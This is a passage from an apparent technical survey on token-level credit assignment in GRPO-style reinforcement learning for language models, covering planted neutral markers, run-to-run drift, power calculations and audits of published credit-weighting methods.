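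The random-weight control has a published precedent in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which included a version of GRPO that draws each token's weight uniformly between 0 and 1. Such weights average 0.5 and their squares average one-third. Without rescaling, they would halve the average push on useful steps, so the model would learn more slowly. They would also cut the variance of the marker's pushes by two-thirds, which could be mistaken for a large improvement. Doubling the weights restores the average push and makes the marker's variance a third larger than under plain GRPO. Slower learning can make any arm look better in this way, so the experimenter should compare arms at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of updates.

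The experiment needs the random-reward control because clipping can widen the spread by itself, and an experimenter might otherwise blame broadcast credit for that effect. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on random rewards, with clipping limits equally far above and below 1, and entropy fell in all three. For a marker that starts at an even split, lower entropy means the log-odds move away from zero. Some runs would move up and others down, so the average would stay near zero while the spread grew.

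The experimenter should compare the real-reward and random-reward arms after equal numbers of groups that contain both successes and failures. Coin-toss rewards almost always produce such a mix in a group of eight, whereas real rewards often produce groups with all successes or all failures, which give no update.

Larger groups may be the hardest baseline for Monte Carlo credit to beat. Suppose the method samples nine continuations from each of five evenly spaced points in a response. The average continuation is half a response long, so each rollout requires another 22.5 responses' worth of text. A group of eight then requires as much text as a plain group of 188. Averaging over 188 rollouts instead of eight cuts the variance of the push on the marker by a factor of 23.5, while sampling nine continuations at each end of the marker cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. If the marker is at the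 opening, plain GRPO with larger groups should therefore drift less for the same compute. If the marker comes after the solution, Monte Carlo credit drifts less, because it is exactly zero when every continuation succeeds, while larger groups only shrink the noise.

### Measuring the spread across runs

Theory predicts that the log-odds of incidental phrases will change by zero on average under both broadcast and exact step credit, so a method that causes large drift could produce the same average as one that causes none. The useful measure is the variance of the log-odds across repeated runs or many planted markers.

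For example, suppose the log-odds after training have a standard deviation of 1.0 under broadcast credit and 0.47 under Monte Carlo credit, which is a 4.5-fold difference in variance. In about two-thirds of runs, the share of responses that open with "work" would then be between 27% and 73% under broadcast credit and between 38% and 62% under Monte Carlo credit.

The average is still worth recording as a check for bias in the credit signal. One experiment in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* based the sign of a token's credit on whether extra information made the token more or less likely, provided the change exceeded a threshold. This reversed the usual sign for 1.5% to 5% of tokens, depending on the threshold. Tokens that concerned only surface form got positive credit far more often than negative, so training reinforced them disproportionately. A planted marker could reveal this kind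 of bias as a consistent shift towards one phrase.

The spread is easiest to interpret while most runs are still between about 20% and 80%. Once one phrase reaches 95%, few rollouts contain the other, and further changes become slow and irregular. The experimenter should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and choose the comparison time in advance.

### How many runs are enough

Variances are harder to compare than averages. If the log-odds across runs follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the ratio of two sample variances is also roughly normal, with variance $4/(n-1)$ for $n$ runs per arm. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, detecting a true variance ratio $r$ takes about

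$$n \approx 1 + \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

This gives 15 runs per arm for a 4.5-fold ratio and about 65 for a twofold ratio. The exact calculation uses the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two sample variances from normal data.

| True variance ratio | Runs per arm, approximation | Runs per arm, F test |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 66 | 68 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic, because the F test with 15 runs per arm has a power of 77.5% against a 4.5-fold ratio. Smaller experiments would usually miss the effect, since power falls to about 45% with eight runs per arm and 24% with five.

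The assumption of normal data is a greater concern, because a few extreme runs can dominate a variance. Repeated runs can be uneven. In Mao and colleagues' accuracy results, for example, half the runs at one checkpoint produced most of the average gain. If the log-odds had an excess kurtosis of 3, which is moderately heavy-tailed, the test for a 4.5-fold ratio would need about 36 runs per arm instead of 15. If a pilot with the broadcast arm showed heavy tails, the experimenter could use a test that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as Brown–Forsythe, which compares the runs' distances from their arm's median.

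Planting several markers in each run would save compute. If the model chooses each phrase independently, the markers' direct pushes are uncorrelated, even when the markers appear in the same rollout. Coupling can still make the markers' changes correlated. If $m$ markers have changes with pairwise correlation $c$, the effective number of measurements is about $m/(1+(m-1)c^2)$. Twenty markers count as about 17 if the correlation is 0.1, but only about seven if it is 0.3. The analysis should therefore treat markers from one run as a cluster, and several independent runs are still needed.

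Six arms of 16 runs each would total 96 runs. Mao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model 32 times in each of two conditions, with 500 updates per run, so experiments of roughly this size are possible. The Monte Carlo and larger-group arms would need by far the most compute and would gain the most from multiple markers.

### A marker that accompanies a good method

The neutral openings test for drift. Testing for coupling requires a phrase that the model tends to use alongside something that does raise the reward.

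Suppose the model can solve the training problems by factoring or by listing cases, and factoring succeeds more often. After starting on a method, it writes either "Now for the details" or "Now for the specifics". Fine-tuning makes it write "details" 80% of the time after factoring and 20% of the time after listing. The phrase must come after the method because otherwise the model would learn to factor after writing "details". Forcing that word would then raise the success rate, so it would not be a neutral marker.

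As reinforcement learning makes factoring more common, "details" will become more common too, even if the model's choice of word after each method stays the same. The rise alone therefore isn't evidence of coupling. To test for coupling, the experimenter should save a set of partial solutions that stop just before the remark, and measure the log-odds of the two words on them before and after training. If "details" has become more likely after identical text, updates elsewhere have probably changed the model's choice of word.

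Here the average across runs is informative because the marker's own credit contributes nothing on average. Half the runs should pair "specifics" with factoring instead, to rule out a general preference for one word. With 16 runs, the test could detect an average shift of about 0.75 standard deviations towards whichever word was paired with factoring.

Theory predicts that Monte Carlo credit will not remove this shift. If Monte Carlo credit produced a clearly smaller shift than broadcast credit after the same increase in factoring, that part of the theory would be wrong. Random rewards should produce no consistent shift, because they do not consistently reinforce factoring.

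### Weaker methods for natural text

Researchers did not plant most of a trained model's habits, so they have to look for them in ordinary output. The simplest method is to count phrases at successive checkpoints. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for, and warns that frequency alone does not identify one. A proof, for example, may need the word "therefore" many times. The counts must also include a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, because a phrase may already be present by then. The phrase in *Chunky Post-Training*, for instance, came from fine-tuning data.

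Reinforcement learning can also make a phrase more frequent by narrowing the model's choices overall. *BODHI* (2026) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to related models trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate another model's output. It sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 shared starting texts. The models trained with verifiable rewards chose the most common meaning more often and produced fewer distinct continuations. A favourite phrase could therefore become more frequent even if training did not specifically reinforce it. Comparing it with phrases that were equally common before training would help separate specific reinforcement from general narrowing.

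Changes in accuracy can also distort the counts. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of correct responses and 50% of wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the phrase's overall frequency falls from 32% to 29%, even though its frequency in each kind of response has not changed. To avoid this, researchers can compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, or compare only prompts that both models solve, though the second approach leaves out failures.

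Another method is to measure whether rollouts with the phrase succeed more often than other rollouts for the same prompt. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between prompts, but it does not show that the phrase caused the success. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adjusted token scores using their association with correct answers. The method promoted "Keywords" and "Vocabulary" because these words appeared on scraped web pages with correct solutions. It suppressed "because" and "while", which were common in long, rambling answers. Comparing rollouts of similar length would reduce the association with rambling answers, but not the association with scraped pages.

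Searching through many phrases also produces chance findings. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) shows that among $V$ uninformative tokens, the expected number whose association with a label exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ by chance is at least

$$V\,\big(1-\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the chance association and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 neutral phrases and a threshold of three standard deviations, 13 or 14 would appear to help. Researchers should therefore choose the phrases on one set of rollouts and test them on another.

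Deletion and swap tests come closer to showing causation because they change the text and measure the result. Their main weakness is that an odd replacement can harm the response even if the original word did nothing useful. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) reduced this problem by replacing tokens only with others of the same part of speech and similar frequency. It tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For actions with positive credit, performance differed by 13.7 percentage points between replacing the tokens with high shares of the credit and replacing those with low shares. Sorting tokens instead by surprisal (how improbable they were under the model) gave a gap of only 4.8 points, so surprisal alone doesn't explain the result. But a swap test measures a token's current effect on success, so it can't show whether training made the token more common.

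Finally, another language model can label each sentence in the responses as useful, redundant or mistaken. This works on any text, but it measures how useful a sentence looks to a reader, which may differ from its effect on the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to solve mazes with written reasoning, then trained them further with GRPO. Accuracy improved, but the validity of the reasoning did not consistently improve and in several cases declined. An annotator that marked every invalid step as harmful could therefore misjudge what those models needed to reach an answer. Checking a sample of the labels with swap tests would show how often this happens.

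| Method | Confound from length | Confound from entropy | Confound from unequal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | Long responses contain more phrases | General narrowing favours common phrases | Correct and wrong responses differ in wording |
| Association with reward | Rambling answers fail more often | Confident wording may accompany easy problems | Groups with uniform results drop out |
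| Deletion or swap | A swap may change the response's length | Replacing a near-certain token may disrupt the text | Success near 0% or 100% leaves little room for change |
| Model annotation | Long responses offer more to label | Predictable wording may look like filler | A correct answer may make its steps look useful |

### Published experiments that come close

A brief search in October 2026 found no published experiment that planted a verified neutral marker and compared credit schemes. The search used five preprint queries and one wider web query, with terms such as planted phrase, superstitious behaviour, neutral drift, hitchhiking and verbal tics. Six queries are too few to rule out such an experiment.

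Some studies show that reinforcement learning can strengthen planted phrases or patterns, but the planted content was rewarded rather than neutral. When Clay and colleagues rewarded their film quotation, one model's use of it rose from 14.0% to 98.7%. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) found that a few misleading examples in a reward model's training data were enough to make the reward model favour certain patterns, which could then spread to a large proportion of the trained model's output.

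The closest match is *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026). Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on grade-school maths, using a variant of GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. They trained each model five times this way, with different random seeds, and five times with supervised fine-tuning for comparison. To measure how far the language had drifted, they cut the reasoning off at ten points and asked other models to guess the answer without seeing the question. They then repeated the test with guesses from the other four runs of the same model and training method.

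For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learning runs were worse at reading one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned runs were, even at checkpoints with similar accuracy. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, as one would expect from a random walk. Qwen showed the opposite. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, so it may have had less need to develop new ways of reasoning.

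The test does not fully separate drift in different directions from a general loss of clarity. Outside models also followed the Llama and Gemma reasoning less well after reinforcement learning, so the other runs might have followed it poorly even if all five had drifted the same way. Comparing how well each run reads its own reasoning and that of the others would help distinguish these explanations. Sullivan and Koller did not show that the changes in language were neutral, and all their reinforcement-learning runs used the same form of credit.

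## Tests of whether credit signals find the tokens that matter

Finer credit assignment can avoid reinforcing the verbal tic in the divisor example only if its signal gives the tic a lower score than the factoring step. Researchers can check this without a full training run by scoring every token in a set of finished responses, then changing some tokens to see which changes affect the answer.

A credit signal can miss a token that mattered or give a high score to one that did not. The second error is worse for incidental content, because a method that uses the signal will then reinforce filler more strongly than plain GRPO would. Published checks mostly measure whether signals miss tokens that mattered.

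### Swapping one token at a time

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* introduces a token-weighting method called OAR and provides the most direct check, an "oracle" that labels each token of a correct response as causal or not. To label a token, the researchers replace it with the model's second most likely choice and let the model finish greedily, always taking the most likely next token. If the new answer is wrong, the token counts as causal. In the divisor example, replacing "untangle" with "solve" would presumably still lead to 12, but writing 2² instead of 2³ would lead to 9.

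This test needs a new continuation for every token, so OAR uses cheaper estimates during training. The perturbation version replaces one token with a padding token, a blank filler symbol, and leaves everything else in place, including the text that follows. It then compares the model's probabilities for the final answer before and after:

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{answer}} \,\|\, P_{\text{answer}}^{(-t)}\big)$$

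$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Masking the token cannot change the probability of the right answer by more than $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, so with a score of 0.02 the change is at most 10 percentage points.

The gradient version adds a little random noise to the vectors for all the reasoning tokens at once, then calculates how strongly the divergence responds to each vector. Without the noise, the divergence would be at its minimum and every gradient would be zero. One backward pass through the model scores the whole response.

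The researchers sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, ranked the tokens by each method's score, and counted how many of the oracle's causal tokens fell in the top K%. Both versions of OAR found substantially more of them than entropy did at every value of K, and the perturbation version found the most. The paper plots recall but doesn't tabulate the values. Recall was highest when the researchers summarised the model's answer by averaging the model's raw scores over the answer's tokens, and lowest when they reduced the answer to a single likelihood.

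Entropy is better at ruling tokens out than at picking tokens that deserve credit, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats a token's credit as the information the token carries about the outcome, and shows that entropy sets an upper limit on that information. If the model was certain to write a token, seeing it reveals nothing about whether the response will succeed. A high-entropy token may carry a lot of information or, like the verbal tic, none. *CreditFilter* reports a matching pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. When a response's tokens are ranked from highest to lowest entropy, the chance that a token is a fork, where the reasoning can change course, falls exponentially down the ranking.

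### From recall to false credit

Recall does not show how many incidental tokens also reach the top of the ranking. Call that share the false-credit rate. If a fraction $f$ of tokens is causal, and the top fraction $k$ contains a share $r$ of them, then

$$\text{false-credit rate} = \frac{k - r f}{1 - f}$$

With invented values of $f = 5\%$ and $k = 20\%$, the formula gives:

| Recall | False-credit rate | Share of the top group that is not causal |
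|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.9% | 90% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 80% |
| 100% | 15.8% | 75% |

Doubling recall from 40% to 80% lowers the false-credit rate by only about two points. When causal tokens are rare, most tokens in the top group are not causal, whichever signal selects them. A large gain in recall can therefore leave incidental content almost as likely to be reinforced as before.

Calculating the exact share of non-causal tokens that OAR boosts would require both the recall values and the fraction of tokens that the oracle labels causal, but the training settings give a bound. OAR boosts the top 60% of tokens, so if no more than a fifth of tokens are causal, it boosts at least half of the non-causal ones even with perfect recall. If only 5% are causal, the minimum is 58%. OAR then rescales the weights to average 1, which returns tokens just above the threshold to uniform credit or below. Fewer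 non-causal tokens therefore end up with extra credit than the bound suggests, but the method was not designed to keep that number near zero.

### Masking whole steps

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) masked spans such as equations and sentences, because single tokens often mean little alone. It replaced each span with an equal number of padding tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the response's final answer fell. Spans whose masking caused a larger fall received more weight in DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

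The test covered 13,737 spans from 1,467 responses to grade-school maths problems. Chains of equations appeared in 28.3% of the spans with the largest falls and in 2.5% of the spans with small ones. Sentences that only set up an equation appeared in 3.7% and 10.1% respectively. Spans in the middle third of a response mattered more on average than those at either end. The ranking broadly fits what a reader would expect, with calculations high and setup low.

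One of the paper's worked examples fits less well. The problem asks how many of 36 buffet dishes a boy who avoids mango can eat, and the answer is 28. The table gives five of the nine spans. The weights come from the paper's formula, which maps the lowest score in a response to 0.5 and the highest to 4. This calculation treats every published score as a fall in probability, which is an assumption.

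| Span | Score | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Break down the problem step by step" | 387 | 1.92 |
| Mango salsa dishes: 3 | 211 | 1.04 |
| Fresh mango dishes: 1/6 × 36 = 6 | 806 | 4.00 |
| All mango dishes: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 646 | 3.20 |
| Final step: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 | 0.50 |

The stock opening has the third-highest score of the nine spans. Its weight is above the average of 1.56 and almost four times that of the subtraction that produces the answer. In a successful response, this method would reinforce the opening more than most of the solution. One example is not enough to estimate a false-credit rate, but finer credit should not reinforce this kind of phrase.

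The masking itself may account for some of that score. Khandoga and colleagues found that masking longer spans had larger effects, with a correlation of magnitude 0.56, so length alone could account for about 31% of the variation. A longer span contains more information, but masking it also inserts more padding, and the test cannot separate these two effects. The raw scores are also implausibly large for log-probabilities of a short number, so the ranking of the spans is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

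For 3.5% of the spans, masking made the answer more likely. Most of these distractors were headings or repeated facts, and 76.1% came from incorrect responses, which Khandoga and colleagues took as a sign that verbose reasoning goes with failure. However, incorrect responses supplied 82.9% of all spans, so distractors were more common in correct responses (about 4.9% of spans) than in incorrect ones (about 3.2%). The masking method gives distractors in correct responses low but positive weights, so it still reinforces them.

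### Telling the model how it did

Giving the model a hint provides another group of signals that take little compute. In self-distillation, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its response after being given the right answer or a verdict on its work, and training uses the change in probability to guide credit assignment. This assumes that a token helped if the hint makes it more likely.

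*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* tested this assumption on 400 responses to 100 maths problems. Qwen3 models scored each response under two prompts, one calling the solution correct and brilliant and the other calling it wrong and terrible. If the signal tracked credit, its sign should have reversed between the two prompts, as GRPO's does between success and failure. Most tokens' scores barely changed under either prompt. Of the tokens whose scores changed noticeably under both, between 91.4% and 95.8% changed in the same direction.

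The tokens with large shifts were mostly words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly shifted. The paper calls the first group highly substitutable based on the kind of word, without testing whether swapping the words changed success. That is a weak basis for "Wait", which can introduce a correction that saves the response. The same word can also shift a lot in some places and hardly at all in others. "The" had the most large upward shifts, with 8,328, but hardly shifted in 66,152 other places.

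Even so, a method that gave extra credit to large shifts would give much of it to connecting words. In the experiment described earlier, which let such shifts reverse the sign of a token's credit, training collapsed. Reward fell from about 0.8 to zero within roughly 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". The faulty credit signal here filled the output with empty text, which plain GRPO did not do on the same task.

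The paper's own method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), uses the shifts in the opposite way, lowering the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% and spreading the removed credit over the rest of the response. Its average accuracy on five competition benchmarks was 4.7 points higher than GRPO's with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter one. But a variant that raised the weight of the same tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO. If the signal reliably marked wasted credit, that variant should have done worse than GRPO.

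CSCR's effect on drift would also be small. A weight of 0.8 reduces a neutral word's typical random drift by at most 20%, whereas the nine-continuation Monte Carlo estimate described earlier reduces it by more than half.

### Changing what should not matter

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, also kept the response fixed, but changed details of the prompt that leave the problem and its answer the same. They used four edits: a paraphrase, a one-letter typo, an irrelevant setting such as a classroom warm-up, and a meaningless string at the end. Their method, SCAPO, measures how far each edit moves the probability of a token, from $p_0$ to $p_k$:

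$$d = \frac{|p_0 - p_k|}{(p_0 + p_k)/2}$$

If paraphrasing the question makes a token much less likely, the model's choice of that token depended partly on the question's wording. Pan and colleagues call this shift a proxy for spurious dependence and measured it at 870,586 token positions in responses from Qwen3-4B-Base. The shift was 2.74 times the average for words of reflection such as "however" and "check", 2.32 times for connectives such as "thus", 0.47 times for mathematical symbols, and 0.37 times for numbers.

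Some of this contrast would appear even if the edits disturbed the scores of every kind of token equally. A small change $\delta$ in the score of a token with probability $p$ changes its log-probability by about $(1-p)\delta$, so the same change moves a token at 50% about fifty times as much as one at 99%. Numbers inside a calculation are often nearly certain, so their log-probabilities would move little. Comparing tokens of equal probability would show how much of the pattern comes from spurious dependence and how much from ordinary uncertainty.

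The measure can also miss a verbal tic completely. If a model opens every solution with the same phrase however the question is worded, the phrase counts as stable. SCAPO would flag a newer habit that appears only after certain wordings, but it would also flag a useful choice of method that the wording happened to suggest.

To check whether unstable tokens do harm, Pan and colleagues blocked them while the untrained model was writing. At each step they removed the least stable candidates, up to 80% of the total probability. On 1,000 questions, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 30.0%, with 202 wrong answers becoming right and 60 right answers becoming wrong. The signal clearly picks up something that affects success. However, the baseline used unrestricted sampling, which often lets a base model pick unlikely and mistaken tokens. A lower sampling temperature would be a useful control, because it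 favours likely tokens and might have produced part of the gain.

In training, SCAPO subtracts a small amount from the advantage of unstable tokens and adds nothing for stable ones. A token two standard deviations less stable than average loses 0.02. This is small compared with a broadcast advantage of around 1, but it doesn't depend on the reward, so it pushes in the same direction every time. If the neutral marker from the eight-rollout example were that unstable and its alternative were average, the subtraction would add up to a push of about −40 over 1,000 prompts, which is close to the typical random drift of 48, and it would exceed the drift over longer training.

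SCAPO could therefore make a neutral habit steadily rarer, which exact step credit cannot do. The habit would become rarer because it was sensitive to wording, whether or not it was useless. Pan and colleagues apply the correction only during the first fifth of training.

### Scrambling the credit

Three of the methods have a random-weight control. OAR and the span-masking study used random weights, and Pan and colleagues shuffled SCAPO's corrections within each response. The table shows accuracy in percent. Benchmarks differ between methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

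| Method and model | Uniform credit | Random or shuffled | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| OAR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| OAR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.7 |
| Span masking, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Span masking, Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| Span masking, Llama 3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| SCAPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 12.6 | 13.7 | 17.7 |

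In every row, the scrambled version gained at most about a fifth of what the real signal gained, and in most rows it gained nothing. Uneven weights alone therefore do not explain the improvement. Khandoga and colleagues also inverted their weights, giving the most weight to the spans that mattered least, and accuracy fell 0.3 to 1.8 points below uniform credit on all three models. When Pan and colleagues replaced their harmless edits with ones that changed the answer, the average fell to 11.7%, below plain GRPO.

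Span masking produces small gains, and not in every setting. With three seeds per model, only the Qwen2.5-3B result was statistically significant at the end of training, and the method did not help on a code-writing benchmark. When Pan and colleagues ran it as a baseline on eight harder maths measures, it scored 1.4 points higher than GRPO on one model and 0.5 points higher on another.

Recall is also an imperfect guide to training gains. Entropy identified substantially fewer causal tokens than OAR, but weighting by entropy still produced about a quarter to three-fifths of OAR's gain over GRPO, depending on the model.

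### Cutting credit to low-scoring tokens

To stop hitchhiking, a method has to rely on its lowest-ranked tokens being unimportant, and aggressive attempts to do this have performed poorly. A version of OAR that only reduced weights, without boosting the top-ranked tokens, scored 70.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.8% for plain GRPO. A version that only boosted scored even lower, at 61.3%, and its training became unstable. CSCR's training collapsed when it could remove up to half or all of the credit from sensitive tokens, instead of at most a fifth.

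The CSCR paper attributes the collapse to moving too much credit to the remaining tokens, but its own measurements make this doubtful. Only 15% to 18% of tokens crossed the sensitivity threshold, so removing all their credit would have raised the other tokens' credit by only about a fifth, unless sensitive tokens became much more common during training. Another possible cause is coupling, in which updates to the calculations also change the probabilities of words such as "So" and "But". Because those words get no credit, the reward doesn't correct them when they go wrong. If coupling is the explanation, a low score doesn't mean a word can safely be left out of training.

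### How far to trust the tests

The tests differ in what they change and in whether the model gets to rewrite the text that follows.

| Test | What changes | Text after the change | What the test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR oracle | One token, to the runner-up | Model rewrites it greedily | Whether the answer turns wrong |
| OAR perturbation | One token, to padding | Stays the same | Change in answer probabilities |
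| Span masking | One span, to padding | Stays the same | Fall in the answer's probability |
| CSCR | A verdict in the prompt | Stays the same | Change in each token's probability |
| SCAPO | Irrelevant wording in the prompt | Stays the same | Change in each token's probability |

Only the oracle measures success or failure. The two masking tests measure the model's confidence in an answer, and CSCR and SCAPO do not use the answer.

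Models rarely see padding in the middle of a sentence, so a masked response may confuse the model for reasons unrelated to the missing words. This problem is acknowledged in both masking papers. The oracle's runner-up token is a more natural replacement, but where the model was almost certain of its first choice, the runner-up may be an error and so also read unnaturally. Where there are many good options, the runner-up may be a synonym, and swapping it in reveals little about the larger choice.

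**Redundancy.** When a step is masked but later text stays in place, the model can read the result there. In the divisor example, masking the factorization barely changes the answer because the next line still ends in "= 12 divisors". The mathematical limit on OAR's score still holds, but it applies to a response that keeps the rest of the solution. The buffet example may show the same effect, since the low-scoring subtraction comes just before a sentence that repeats the 28.

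Rewriting the later text avoids this copying, but redundant spans can still hide each other's effects. If either of two checks would catch an error, removing one changes nothing because the other remains. Each check therefore looks useless, although removing both would lower the success rate. Removing spans in pairs would detect this, but ten spans that take ten tests individually take another 45 in pairs, and testing larger combinations quickly becomes impractical.

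The oracle compares a response that the model sampled with a single response that it finished greedily after a token swap. If greedy decoding from that point would have failed even with the original token, every swap there may look causal. Also finishing greedily from the original token, as a control, would reveal this. A single continuation also cannot distinguish a token that always ruins the answer from one that slightly raises the risk of failure.

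Most of these experiments restart a response by feeding its text back to the model. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects estimates of single tokens' credit in grade-school maths. Matteson compared success rates after each of two tokens at points where the model gave them similar probabilities, and ran the experiment three times with identical random seeds, twice from the model's saved internal state and once from the text alone.

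In the main setting, 33.8% of the estimates under text replay had a different sign from the first run, counting changes to or from zero. The two runs from the saved state disagreed on 15.1%. Both figures exclude tokens whose estimated credit was zero in all three runs. Across six settings, text replay raised disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. The paper discloses that Matteson develops a tool for saving model states, but these tests ran on standard software.

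The noise comes from rounding, which varies slightly with how the software groups its requests. These small differences can change a close choice between two words, and with it the rest of the continuation. A repeat with the same seed therefore behaves partly like a new sample, so the noise mostly reflects the ordinary uncertainty of using few continuations. It also averages out, as the mean difference was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It should have little effect on Monte Carlo credit used over many rollouts.

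Text replay does make labels for individual tokens less consistent. Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in magnitude and compared the selections from different runs. In the main setting, a text-replay run and a saved-state run shared 68% of the tokens that either selected, while two saved-state runs shared 84%. Another setting, which is close to OAR's oracle, used a single greedy continuation after the original token and one after its best alternative. There, text replay disagreed with the saved state on 40.2% of estimates, compared with 13.8% for an exact repeat. Some of OAR's measured recall may therefore depend on labels that would change if someone ran the oracle again.

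Software that makes the arithmetic independent of grouping removed all the disagreement in the one setting Matteson tried. This makes the labels repeatable, but each label is still based on the same few continuations.

Agents that use tools are harder to test, because replaying text does not restore a database or a web page. Zhang proves that when that state cannot be restored, logs alone can be insufficient to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. For example, an agent might always click the left button when the page is in one hidden state and the right button when it is in another, and succeed every time. The logs would be equally consistent with the left button always working and the right one working half the time, or with the reverse.

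For ordinary text, researchers could measure false credit directly. At a 50% success rate, confirming that a token changes success by less than about five percentage points takes roughly 770 continuations with the token and 770 with alternatives. Testing every token this way would take too much computation, but researchers could estimate the false-credit rate from a random sample. Testing 200 tokens would take about 300,000 continuations. If nearly all of them proved neutral and the credit signal ranked a fifth of those near the top, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

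## Audits of which tokens GRPO strengthens

An update can raise the probability of one token and lower that of another even when both get the same credit. Tests of a credit signal cannot show this because they stop before the update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the usual account, in which broadcast credit reinforces "irrelevant preamble and filler" as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Researchers can check this by comparing each token's probability before and after an update. The few audits of this kind come closer than any other published evidence to observing hitchhiking, and their results are more favorable to broadcast credit than the usual account would suggest.

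### Before and after one update

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, took a batch of rollouts, recorded the log-probability of every token, carried out one GRPO update, and then recorded the log-probability of the same tokens in the same contexts:

$$\Delta \log p_{i,t} = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

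They called a token boosted if this number was above one-millionth, suppressed if it was below minus one-millionth, and stable in between. They computed both values with the training software because the faster software that generates rollouts gives slightly different probabilities for the same model, and that difference could hide a small change.

In all three Qwen models tested, the probability of nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their rollout's advantage. About half would do so if the advantage had no influence on the direction of change. Successful and failed rollouts also had very similar shares of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were of similar size. We can therefore infer very little from a response's success about whether a typical token in it became more likely.

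A token counts as boosted even if its probability rises only from 50% to 50.00005%, so many of the reversals may be too small to matter. But rounding error probably doesn't explain most of them, because they became much rarer when Cheng and colleagues updated the model only on successful rollouts. The failed rollouts in the batch were evidently moving the probabilities of tokens in the successful ones in the wrong direction.

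### How one token's update moves another

All tokens share the same parameters, so a change made for one token affects others. Let $g_j$ be the direction in parameter space that makes token $j$ more likely. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $N$ tokens, Cheng and colleagues split the change in token $j$ into two parts:

$$\Delta \log p_j \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{N}\Big( \underbrace{A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2}_{\text{own term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle}_{\text{coupling}} \Big)$$

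The own term always has the same sign as the token's advantage. The coupling term sums the influence of every other token in the batch, and each of those tokens has the advantage of its own rollout.

In the divisor example, correct rollouts had an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Suppose one correct rollout and all six wrong ones contain the word "so" in similar places, and that updating on any one occurrence affects the probability of the others as much as its own. The advantages then sum to 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.73, and the word becomes less likely in the correct rollout even though its advantage there is positive.

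Calculating the coupling between all pairs of tokens in a large model would be very expensive, so Cheng and colleagues approximated it with the model's last layer, which turns an internal state $h$ into scores for the possible next tokens. There the coupling is a product of two factors:

$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \;\approx\; \langle h_j, h_k \rangle \cdot \phi_{j,k}, \qquad \phi_{j,k} \approx (1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k) \ \text{ if both tokens are the same word}$$

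Here $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ are the probabilities that the model gave the word in the two places. The second factor is 0.49 if both probabilities are 30%, and 0.0001 if both are 99%. For two different words, the factor is usually close to zero unless the model gives both words substantial probability in the same place. Coupling should therefore occur mainly between occurrences of the same word where the model was unsure about it.

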